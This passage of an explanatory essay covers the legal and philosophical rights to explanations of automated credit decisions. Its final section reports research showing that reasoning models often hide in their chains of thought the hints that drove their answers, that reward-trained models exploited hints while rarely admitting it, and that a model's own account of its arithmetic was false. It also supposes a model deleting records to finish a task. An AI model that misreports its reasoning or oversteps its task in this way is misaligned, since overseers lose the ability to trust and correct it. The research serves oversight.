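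If the applicant asked the lender for an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), a good reply might be:

> A computer program refused your application, and no employee took part in the decision. The program used two facts about you: your income is below our threshold, and your file shows a missed payment. It refuses everyone for whom both are true and approves everyone else. If either had been different, it would have approved you. We also have your postcode on file, but the program did not use it.

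This answers only the first of her four questions, why the model gave this output.

Companies often object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. The Court requires a company with this concern to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A court with the full information can also check whether an explanation is true, which an applicant usually can't.

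The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The draft would let a lender rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a human could have made the decision. It would also let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The draft would not change the wording of Article 15(1)(h), but lenders could cite the second change against applicants who want an explanation mainly for use in a lawsuit.

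### What a credit agency must explain about its scores

Lenders often buy a score from a credit agency instead of running their own model. Germany's main agency is SCHUFA. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes how banks used to refer rejected customers to SCHUFA, which replied that the bank had made the decision. The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023 by ruling that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the score is decisive for what a third party, such as a bank, does next (Heuking, 2026). In that case, the agency has to provide the explanation.

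On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on how much SCHUFA has to explain. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the court's reasoning was almost identical in all four cases (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). SCHUFA sorts its data into types, such as past payment defaults, recent credit activity and length of credit history. It then compares each person with statistical groups of people who had similar data in the past. This resembles Salmon's model, although SCHUFA's groups may not be homogeneous in Salmon's sense.

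*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one claimant's case. In October 2023, SCHUFA sent him a table of the scores it had given to companies over the previous year, with a risk rating for each type of data. In the scores sent to a single bank, the estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. The letter did not explain the differences.

The judges held that such a letter is inadequate if the scores really did decide whether he got a contract. SCHUFA would then have to:

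- explain the criteria behind its rating for each type of data;
- explain how it weighs the types against one another;
- address obvious puzzles, such as scores that differ widely.

The judges followed *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and did not require a mathematical formula or an account of every step. They also rejected SCHUFA's general claim that such explanations would reveal a trade secret.

To meet the first two requirements, the agency has to provide more than a list of difference-makers. It has to describe an intermediate stage, in which it turns raw data into ratings, and then how it combines the ratings into a score. This amounts to a simple sketch of the mechanism without the arithmetic. The third requirement is contrastive, because the claimant wants to know why his score was about 2% on one occasion and 22% on another.

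Suppose that the refused applicant's lender had used an agency's score, and that the same agency had given her a better score in March. The agency's explanation might read:

> We rated your income as weak because it is below our threshold, and your payment history as weak because your file shows a missed payment. The two ratings count equally. One weak rating lowers a score moderately, and two lower it sharply. Your score was higher in March because the missed payment was not yet on your file.

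SCHUFA nevertheless won its appeals. The lower court in Dresden had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had affected the claimants. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed and sent the cases back. A person is entitled to this explanation only if a company relied decisively on the score when it decided whether to make, carry out or end a contract. That may exclude the "base score", which SCHUFA says it calculates only for people's own information and never sends to anyone else.

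To make this easier to prove, the judges introduced a presumption. If SCHUFA sent a company a score and the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time, courts will presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on it. Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people now get an explanation only after the damage is done. This disadvantages someone who wants to check her score before applying for a flat. The judges' reading is still defensible because Article 15(1)(h) ties the duty to decisions under Article 22, although the words "at least in those cases" leave room for a wider reading.

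The judges also found two parts of the Dresden order too vague to enforce. One required SCHUFA to reveal how it weighted the criteria that influence the score "most strongly". They seem right, because different attribution methods can rank the same features differently. An order would have to specify what "strongly" means, including which group the agency compares the claimant with.

The other required SCHUFA to explain the score's *Aussagekraft*, meaning how informative or reliable it is. The judges held that the GDPR gives no right to information about a model's scientific soundness. The right to explanation therefore does not cover the applicant's third question, whether the lender's rule reflects a real pattern of repayment.

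### When the law forbids a factor

Since 20 November 2026, section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act has also prohibited the use of address data, age, gender, names or bank account transactions in scores, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026). The industry association Bitkom (2026) had objected to an earlier draft, particularly its blanket ban on address data.

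Germany's data protection authorities, acting jointly as the Datenschutzkonferenz, explain in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) that § 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) applies directly only to automated decisions. They say that a company that justifies other uses of scores by its legitimate interests should take the same restrictions into account when it weighs those interests against the person's.

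A ban like this makes the choice of explanation method legally important. Conditional Shapley values, unlike interventional ones, give the postcode a positive score, so a German lender that sent them to its customers would appear to admit using a forbidden factor when it had not. To show that it complies, the lender needs interventional evidence that changing the postcode never changes the output.

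That evidence would not show that people in high-default postcodes get loans as often as others. The lender refuses them four times as often, and a ban on using addresses would not change that. Someone who wants to know why people in her neighbourhood get fewer loans is asking about the statistical relevance of postcode to refusal, and about the differences in income that explain it.

### When a person makes the decision

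Many lenders have an employee look at a model's output before deciding. If the employee does more than follow the score, the decision is not solely automated, and Article 15(1)(h) may not apply.

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive covers more of these cases because it applies whenever a credit check "involves" automated processing of personal data. National rules under the directive have applied since 20 November 2026, according to the Austrian parliament. Consumers can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit check, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask for a review of the credit check and the decision.

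The word "risks" could make this a wider right than the GDPR's. The directive doesn't define it. If it includes the risk of error, the lender might have to tell the applicant how often its rule is wrong. With the invented repayment figures used earlier, 60% of the people it refuses would have repaid. A reply under the directive might add this to the explanation she would get under the GDPR:

> We used a program to assess you based on the records of other people with a low income and a missed payment. We estimate that 60% of them would repay, and we require 70%. The program cannot determine whether the missed payment on your file is a mistake or why you missed it. You can give us your view, and an employee will review our decision if you ask.

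The percentages answer part of her third question, and the comparison with 70% partly justifies the decision. A lender that interprets "risks" narrowly would leave them out.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation makes using the output of a "high-risk" system, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. The person affected can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. She must consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so it adds little for consumer loans. It could matter more to a self-employed person who wants a loan for her business, because the Consumer Credit Directive does not protect business borrowers. If a loan officer had refused her after seeing the model's output,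 the lender might write:

> An AI system recommended that we refuse your application because of your low income and a missed payment. Our loan officer read the recommendation and your business plan, and was free to approve the loan. The loan officer refused it because the plan did not show how your income would rise.

Here the main element of the decision was not an input to the model, so even a complete and true description of the model could not have explained this refusal. The explanation also has to cite the loan officer's reasons, and people can be mistaken about why they followed or ignored a recommendation.

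The start date of this right is less clear. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postpones the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission's draft of November 2025 did not include Article 86 among the rules to postpone, so on that wording the right would keep its original date. But the draft did include the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk, so a lender could argue that the right does not yet have any high-risk system to apply to.

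### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

The AI Act also requires explanations that applicants never see. Developers must prepare technical documentation of the system's design and logic, and give the organisations that use it instructions for interpreting and overseeing it. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) compares ten explanation methods with these duties and with Article 86.

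A legal expert on the team first translated each duty into technical properties:

| Property | Article 86: for the person affected | Articles 13–14: for the system's users | Article 11: technical documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites only features that influence the output | required | preferable | required |
| Leaves out no feature that influences it | required | required | required |
| Stays stable when the input changes slightly | required | required | required |
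| Resists manipulation | partly required | required | required |
| Uses few features or short rules | required | not required | not required |
| Covers | one decision | one decision and the whole model | the whole model |

The researchers then marked every method from 1 to 5 on each property and averaged the marks, giving most weight to what the law requires. For Article 86, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1, followed by Anchors with 0.68 and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to build rules, with 0.67. LIME's marks give 0.40 by the same formula. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the rankings.

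The table of duties is more useful than the rankings because it shows that one explanation cannot serve everyone. An applicant needs a short explanation of her own case, while technical documentation has to be detailed and cover the whole model. The rankings are harder to trust. They rest on marks that ChatGPT first estimated. The researchers say they revised every mark, but the marks are still judgements based on published papers, and the check on the legal weights doesn't test them. Sovrano and colleagues also warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

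SHAP's marks look especially generous. It got 5 out of 5 for citing only features that influence the output, provided the values are exact. But even exact conditional values can attribute influence to a feature the model ignores, as they do with the postcode. SHAP also got 4 out of 5 for resisting manipulation, although Slack and colleagues built biased classifiers whose bias it failed to reveal.

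A more basic problem is that none of the ten methods can describe a system's role in a procedure that also involves people, which is half of what Article 86 requires. In the example above, SHAP's output would not include the loan officer's reasons.

### Principal reasons in the United States

American law has required lenders to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires the lender to indicate the principal ones. It is not enough to tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The refused applicant might receive this:

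> We are unable to approve your application. Our principal reasons are: income insufficient for amount of credit requested; delinquent past or present credit obligations.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires the lender to name only factors that it scored, including every principal one. The explanation therefore has to be true, as in Europe. But the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence", for example, without saying that the applicant hadn't lived at her address for long enough. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

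In guidance circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to machine learning. It told lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons, and that they may not choose the closest item on a sample form if it doesn't reflect the real reason. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, but the Act and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons. The changes to Regulation B that the CFPB proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination and would not change the rules on notices.

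Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, combined this approach with a requirement similar to Article 86. It required a statement of the principal reasons for the decision, how and how much the AI system contributed to it, and what kinds of data the system processed. State legislators addressed the subject again in 2026 with SB 26-189.

The principal reasons a lender lists depend on how it chooses them. For scoring systems, the commentary to Regulation B accepts two methods, as well as any other that gives similar results. In both, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average, either that of all applicants or that of applicants who only just passed.

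To see how these methods work, suppose the lender rewrites its rule as a scorecard. Applicants get 50 points for an adequate income and 50 for having no missed payment, and they need at least 50 to pass. The scorecard refuses the same people as the original rule. Raising the pass mark to 100 would turn it into the stricter rule that refuses anyone with either flag.

| | Points for income | Points for payment record |
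|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all applicants | 25 | 30 |
| Average of those who just pass, with a pass mark of 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Average of those who just pass, with a pass mark of 100 | 50 | 50 |

She scores 25 points below the average for all applicants on income and 30 below on her payment record, so the missed payment ranks first. Written as negative numbers, these shortfalls are the interventional Shapley values of her points total. American lenders were therefore using a simple form of feature attribution long before machine-learning researchers adopted Shapley values.

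The comparison with all applicants does not use the pass mark, so it gives the same result under both rules. The other comparison changes from shortfalls of 20 and 30 to a tie at 50, but the notice lists the reasons without the numbers. She would read the same two reasons under either rule, so she could not tell from the notice or from LIME's bar chart whether clearing the missed payment would be enough.

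## Reasons for a decision and the power to contest it

Suppose the refused applicant never missed a payment, but a clerk mistakenly ticked the box for one on her file. The lender can still explain its refusal completely by saying that her file shows a low income and a missed payment, and that the model refuses everyone whose file shows both. These statements are true, but the lender has not given her a good reason for the refusal.

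Some philosophers and lawyers conclude that an organisation should give the person affected by a decision a justification for it, rather than the causes of the model's output. On their view, only a justification explains the decision to her.

### Causes and reasons

Maya Krishnan uses this distinction to argue against treating interpretability as a goal. According to Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan points out that the causal path through a neural network does not straightforwardly correspond to reasons for its output. If we ask someone why she gave an answer and she describes her neurons firing, we learn a cause but not her reason. Krishnan adds that people want interpretable models mainly to achieve other goals, such as fairness, and that there may be other ways to achieve those goals. For example, an auditor can check a lender's predictions against later repayments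 without looking inside the model. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) applies a similar distinction to credit scoring. Philosophers distinguish how someone arrives at a conclusion (the context of discovery) from the reasons that support it (the context of justification). A judge's intuitions and biases may influence a ruling, but the written judgment has to set out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them. Górski thinks lenders should do the same. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert has decided the case, and a bank that relies on a credit score should not simply cite the score. Górski calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because they formally comply with the law without giving customers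 anything they can use.

Asking only for a justification is not enough, because a justification can be sound and still conceal how the lender treats people. In the invented repayment example from earlier, the lender could tell the applicant that 60% of people with her income and payment record would repay, and that it requires 70%. This would justify refusing her, whatever the model had computed. Suppose the model refused people who had both a missed payment and a high-default postcode. The lender could give her the same justification while approving the 40 people in every 1,000 who have the same income and payment record but live elsewhere. Someone would have to find out what the model does to discover this.

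Górski suggests that language models could eventually write these justifications from the facts of a case and the output of explanation tools. Because these models can produce convincing falsehoods, Górski would add a layer of explicit rules about how the scoring system works. Górski thus seems to concede that a justification must be based on a true explanation.

Even a true explanation may not be enough for people to judge a decision. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes inscrutable models, whose rules people cannot follow, from nonintuitive models, whose rules people can follow without seeing why they make sense. The loan model is neither, but a lender's model would be nonintuitive if it refused everyone who filled in the form in capital letters, because such people had defaulted more often in the past. Few people could say whether that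 rule was reasonable, even though anyone could understand it.

Selbst and Barocas argue that people normally rely on intuition to judge a rule once it has been described to them. Intuition can identify rules that are obviously good or bad, but it helps much less with the patterns that make machine learning most valuable, which are real but which nobody would have guessed. To judge a strange rule, people need to know why the model has it. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they faced.

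### The moral case for a right

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a right to the reasons for decisions about them because they need those reasons for "informed self-advocacy". This covers having a say in an institution's rules, planning one's life around them, and getting mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. In Kafka's *The Trial*, Josef K. can do none of these because he never learns what he is accused of or how the court works.

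On Vredenburgh's account, an interest gives rise to a right only if the interest is important, widespread and under threat, the right would protect it better than the alternatives, and the burden is tolerable for everyone involved. The argument applies only to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. These include private companies that control goods people need, plausibly including lenders.

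Vredenburgh's right to explanation has two parts. A normative explanation gives the relevant rule and the main reasons for it or for applying it. A causal explanation covers what people would have to do to get the result they want. For a loan, Vredenburgh means what generally leads people to repay, not which changes would flip the model's output. This avoids advice such as closing an old account to hide a missed payment.

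Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that people only need evidence that something went wrong. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for several low-skill jobs that used personality tests, and every employer rejected him. He had bipolar disorder, though no employer had complained about his behaviour since his diagnosis. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and they could not learn from a "red" score why an employer thought the test was relevant or whether it was.

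A general explanation of how a system works is sometimes enough for people to contest its decisions. An Australian government algorithm checked for welfare overpayments by spreading people's annual income evenly across the year. Someone who worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six therefore appeared to have been earning while on benefits. Once public campaigns had explained the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without a detailed account of their own case.

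To keep costs down, Vredenburgh lets organisations describe a complex model by simpler rules that are only approximately true, and proposes free expert help for people using them. The expert help is the better idea, because approximate rules can mislead. An applicant given the rule about missed payments and postcodes, which is approximately true of the loan model, might contest the use of a postcode that the model ignores. Vredenburgh would still rule out some opaque procedures altogether when they distribute serious harms or things people are entitled to.

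### Errors near the applicant

To correct a mistake, people need evidence of one. Freiesleben and colleagues define four levels of error that someone might try to show, from the strongest ground for reversing a decision to the weakest:

- A decision is normatively contestable if it is wrong about the fact the lender cares about, as when the lender refuses someone who would have repaid.
- It is epistemically contestable if it differs from what the person's true features warrant at the lender's own threshold.
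- It is "somewhere contestable" if the model makes an epistemic mistake about at least one case within a chosen distance of hers.
- The model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimated probability is wrong for at least one such case, even if every decision there is right.

Freiesleben and colleagues think only the first two justify overturning a decision. They then ask how much people can achieve by comparing an explanation with their own rules of thumb. Many writers expect explanations to help in this way.

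| Rule of thumb | Explanation that may conflict with it | What a conflict proves |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar people should get the same decision | Counterfactual | At least one nearby decision is wrong |
| Other things being equal, a higher income should not reduce someone's chances | LIME | At least one nearby estimate is wrong |
| Certain facts are enough to settle the decision | Anchors | At least one nearby decision is wrong |

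These theorems assume that the rule of thumb is correct for the cases in question, but it often isn't. The LIME result also requires LIME's linear model to fit closely enough, and the Anchors result requires enough overlap between the anchor and the rule of thumb.

The reasoning behind the first theorem is that if two similar people should get the same decision but get different ones, one of the decisions must be wrong, though the conflict does not show which one.

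Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one input, x, which we can think of as a credit rating between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment equals the rating, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 50%. The model is badly wrong, estimating the probability as 2x for ratings below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest.

| Rating | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
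|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | refuse | refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | refuse | approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | approve | approve |
| 0.70 | 70% | 60% | approve | approve |

A lender refuses a loan to an applicant with a rating of 0.20, and she learns from a counterfactual explanation that 0.26 would have been enough. She objects, correctly, that such a small difference shouldn't matter. But the lender's mistake was approving people at 0.26. If it corrected its model, it would refuse them too, and she would still not get a loan.

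For someone with a rating of 0.60, LIME would show that a higher rating lowers the model's estimate. That relationship is absurd and the estimates are wrong, but the model decides correctly about everyone whose rating is within 0.1 of this person's.

The same thing can happen with real data. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree of unlimited depth on 1,000 German credit records. It classified only 68% of test cases correctly, whereas approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%. The tree refused someone who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This is good evidence that the tree is unreliable near this case, but it doesn't show whether the refusal or the hypothetical approval was the mistake.

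The limit on Anchors is less convincing. If an applicant meets conditions sufficient for approval and the lender refuses her, the refusal is wrong. The counterexample for Anchors avoids this by using an applicant whom the rule of thumb does not cover. Still, this doesn't help Anchors much, because for an applicant the rule does cover, the rule and the refusal would prove the mistake without an anchor.

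### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence. The first is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 70 of them refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. If refusal is correct, 30 models are wrong about her. If approval is correct, 70 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general,

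P(wrong decision) ≥ min { P(approve), P(refuse) }

where the probabilities are over the models that the lender's procedure could have produced.

The 70 to 30 split is a fact about the procedure. It does not mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because the number of other models that would have approved her does not affect whether refusal is correct. The split therefore seems a good reason for someone to look at her case again, but not enough by itself to reverse the decision. Agreement among all 100 models would not prove the decision right either, because they could all have learned the same error from the same data.

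Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law may already entitle people to this information, though they accept that training several equally good models could significantly burden lenders.

The second kind of evidence is that the data were incorrect. If the applicant can prove what her true features are, and the model gives a different decision for them, then the original decision is epistemically contestable, provided that the model is correct. The lender can hardly deny that the model is correct, since it relies on the model. To contest a decision this way, people need to see the data the lender holds on them and try corrected values in the model.

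The third is a neglected fact that overrules the decision. Suppose the applicant did miss a payment, but only because her employer went bankrupt, and she has since found a permanent job. Refusing her may be correct given the three flags but not given everything the lender could know. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosophical principle that people should base their beliefs on all available evidence. They support it with a theorem that using more features never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions if the models are as good as possible.

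As stated, the theorem holds for a threshold of 50% but can fail for others. Suppose 100 people have identical records, 75 of them would repay, and a lender requires a 70% chance of repayment. It approves them all and makes 25 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into 50 people with a 90% chance of repaying and 50 with a 60% chance. The lender approves the first group, making 5 mistakes, and refuses the second, making 30, for a total of 35. But a lender with a 70% threshold is in effect treating a bad loan as 7/3 times as costly as a wrongly refused one. With mistakes weighted this way, their total cost falls from about 58 to about 42, so the evidence still improved the lender's decisions.

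Nobody has trained a model on bankrupt employers, so the applicant has to argue that her chance of repaying is above 70% once the employer's bankruptcy is considered. The lender has to judge her argument without an estimate to compare it with.

### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for contesting a decision. They require enough evidence to trigger a review, but not enough to overturn the decision. A counterfactual that conflicts with common sense might meet this standard. But nearly every model is wrong for some inputs, so a lender that reviewed every such conflict might have to review many correct decisions.

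Huang and Grote also distinguish contestability from two other purposes of explanation, justification and recourse. Justification concerns whether an organisation should use the model at all. It depends on the model's overall record and on matters such as fairness, and the developers and the organisation have to establish it with expert help. Recourse assumes that the person and the organisation are cooperating, but they may be opponents when the person contests a decision, since a lender, for example, can have reasons to hide its mistakes.

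Contesting a decision also usually requires different facts from seeking recourse. An applicant who is told "you would have got an interview if you had been white" can't act on that, but it is strong evidence for a complaint. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to use such a counterfactual even if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got them the interview.

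They go through several ways in which a decision can go wrong and ask whether a counterfactual would reveal the problem:

- Discrimination can depend on a combination of features. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if we change only her race or only her sex, but accept a white man with the same record. With two such features there are three changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023.
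- A pattern that is accurate in general may not apply to a particular person. In one of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual "you would not have been at high risk if you were not vegan" helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see what is wrong with it.
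- The data may be wrong. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She will notice if the counterfactual happens to mention that ratio, but not if it mentions something else. It would be simpler for the bank to ask her to check her record.

Yaojun's thalassaemia is what Freiesleben and colleagues call an overruling fact, and Aisha's record is a case of incorrect data. In both cases, the decisive evidence comes from outside the model.

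Huang and Grote propose letting people repeatedly put their own questions to the model. This stops an organisation from choosing only the counterfactuals that suit it, and lets people use what they know about their own lives. Behm, for example, could have asked whether a better personality score would have got him an interview.

The number of questions has to be limited, because enough answers would let someone copy the model or infer private information about other people. With the loan model, the answers to seven questions, together with the applicant's own result, would reveal the entire rule. People also may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote suggest publishing short summaries of how each model works and providing caseworkers, an idea they take from Vredenburgh. They admit this is expensive and don't say how much cost is acceptable.

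### The payment she never missed

The clerk's mistake on the applicant's file is a fairly easy test for these proposals because it concerns one of the two facts that decided her case. The table shows whether each type of answer would reveal the mistake.

| What the lender gives her | Would she notice the mistake? | What she still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and the facts it used | Yes | Whether the rule is a good one |
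| A full calculation from a network's weights | Only if she can find the entry among the numbers | What the calculation means |
| Interventional Shapley values (0.35, 0.45 and 0) | Probably, because a missed payment counts against her | Whether correcting it is enough |
| LIME's scores (0.67, 0.67 and 0) | Probably, for the same reason | Whether correcting it is enough |
| One counterfactual | Yes if it is about the payment, no if it is about her income | What else the decision depended on |
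| An anchor: "low income and missed payment" | Yes | Whether correcting it is enough |
| A description of the network's mechanism | Yes, if it says what the active neuron detects | Whether the rule is a good one |
| A justification based on repayment rates | Only if it states the facts about her | Whether the model follows the stated reasons |
| A copy of her record | Yes | Whether the entry mattered |

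None of these can prove that the entry is false, so she needs something like a bank statement. She then needs to show that the mistake affected the decision. A single query is enough, because the model approves an applicant with a low income, her postcode and no missed payment. By the standard of Freiesleben and colleagues, the lender should now reverse its decision.

Testing the model on the corrected file is important because a correction doesn't always change the outcome. If the clerk had entered the wrong postcode instead, the lender should correct it, but the refusal would stand. The refusal would also stand after correcting the missed payment under the stricter rule, which refuses anyone with either flag.

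Explanations do well in this table partly because the model is so small. Rudin's example of a form with 130 entries is more realistic. At the error rate Rudin assumes, most such forms would contain a mistake. An explanation short enough to read will leave out most of the entries, while a copy of the form includes them all but doesn't show which are worth disputing. The applicant would do best with a copy of the form and the chance to put a few questions to the model.

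### Critics of the right

Several philosophers doubt that people have a right to explanation. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. Huang and Grote describe two related criticisms. Taylor argues that explanations of algorithms can miss the factors that made the difference, and would rather assess a model's effects on society. Grote and Paulo argue that people need statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret the explanations correctly. They prefer a system like medicine's, in which independent institutions establish that a model is safe.

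Much of the evidence supports these doubts. Popular attribution methods often fail to show whether changing a feature would improve the outcome, and in several experiments explanations did little to help people predict a model's decisions. A right to explanation that only entitled people to a chart of Shapley values would not protect them much.

Critics also charge that the right holds machines to a higher standard than people. Companies, public authorities and even scientists rarely provide the transparency that some people demand of algorithms. A loan officer who refuses someone might give a one-line reason, and nobody can check whether it was the real one. If the law demands much more of a model, lenders may go back to loan officers, even where the officers are less accurate or less fair. Zerilli uses a similar comparison to argue that brief explanations in terms of reasons should normally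 be enough for machines too.

Vredenburgh replies that the right applies to human bureaucracies as well, and that they already have legal duties to give reasons. British employers, for example, must give reasons for a dismissal if the employee requests them, and American agencies must give reasons when they propose new rules. This answers the charge of inconsistency, though it means many human decisions also fail to satisfy the right.

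The standards for models and people can also reasonably differ where the effort of meeting them differs. A lender can rerun its model on a corrected record almost instantly, but it cannot make a loan officer forget the first file and decide again. Letting the applicant test a correction on the model is a stricter requirement than any officer could meet, yet it may take the lender less effort than a conversation.

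Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* gives other reasons to worry more about automated decisions. People lose the chance to argue their case in person, and the model's advice is less likely to make sense to them. When they follow the advice anyway, they reinforce the patterns the model relies on, which makes the system harder to reform.

But Pamuk also criticizes counterfactual explanations, because people have to accept them on authority. If a child-protection agency's algorithm told parents what to change in order to keep their child, they would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice was intrusive and made no sense to them. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system to the public, by standards that citizens have set politically, so that people can challenge it collectively.

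Public justification and independent testing would both help with the applicant's doubts about the lender's rule, because they could show whether people with a low income and a missed payment default more often and whether 70% is a fair threshold. Neither would find the mistake on her file, because a test of the model doesn't check whether a clerk ticked the right box. Huang and Grote object that the critics' alternatives give the individual no role, and the applicant is the person most likely to know that the entry is wrong.

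## What oversight of advanced AI needs explained

People who oversee an advanced AI system are mostly concerned with decisions it has not made yet, whereas the refused applicant wants an explanation of one decision that a lender has already made. Suppose a company is about to let a language model run its servers. The company needs to know what the model will do if a task turns out to be impossible, or if breaking a rule would finish the job faster, and it can't test every such situation beforehand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) includes predicting behaviour in novel situations among the field's aims.

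Overseers ask about past decisions, usually to find out whether the same thing will happen again. If a model deletes a customer's records, it may have mistaken the real database for a test copy. Clearer labels would then prevent a repeat, unless the model would have deleted the records to finish its task even if it had known they were real.

Overseers therefore need an explanation of a pattern of behaviour that extends beyond the tested cases. The closest of Yao's categories is "expectation", which covers what a model will do across applicants. Overseers also want to know whether a system acted for the reason it gives. This question does not arise for the loan model, which only returns "refuse" or "approve", but a language model can also write a plausible but false account of its own behaviour.

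### Explanations when conditions change

Suppose a housing lottery breaks the link between applicants' incomes and their postcodes, and the lender starts asking how many payments applicants have missed instead of only whether they have missed any.

| What the overseer knows | After the housing lottery | After the change of form |
|---|---|---|
| The lender refuses 80% of people with a missed payment and the postcode flag | Wrong, because the rate falls to 50% | No guidance |
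| The two-flag rule | Still right | Unclear for people with two or more missed payments |
| The network's neurons and weights | Still right | Still right, including for people with two or more missed payments |
| A justification based on repayment rates | No guidance on what the model does | No guidance on what the model does |

The 80% figure fails because it depended on where people with low incomes lived. The two-flag rule still holds after the lottery, but it describes a model whose inputs are all yes or no. Only the mechanism covers both changes, because the two small networks that compute the loan rule can respond differently to a second missed payment.

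Calculating a model's decisions from its weights would give the right answers, but only for inputs that someone thinks to enter. Overseers would learn no more from it than from running the model. They need either a description short enough for them to see which inputs to check, or a longer one that a computer can search for problems.

### A model's account of its own reasoning

The easiest way to get an explanation of a language model's action is to read the one the model writes. Developers train "reasoning models" to work through a problem in writing before they answer, producing text called a chain of thought. If that text is faithful to the model's actual reasoning, overseers can read why a model is about to do something and stop it in time.

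Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives a simple example of a model's account being false. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one path through the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This schoolbook method justifies the answer, but it isn't the method the model used.

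*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested stated reasoning more systematically. As *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the design, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that an expert favours one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude's mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

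Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate also varied by type of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Share of chains of thought that acknowledged it |
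|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages are more useful for comparing hints and models than as absolute rates. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier score. Young attributes the increase partly to more explicit hints and a different way of judging the texts. A second way of judging the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

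Users who see only a model's final answer learn much less than those who also see its chain of thought. In a rough keyword search, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%.

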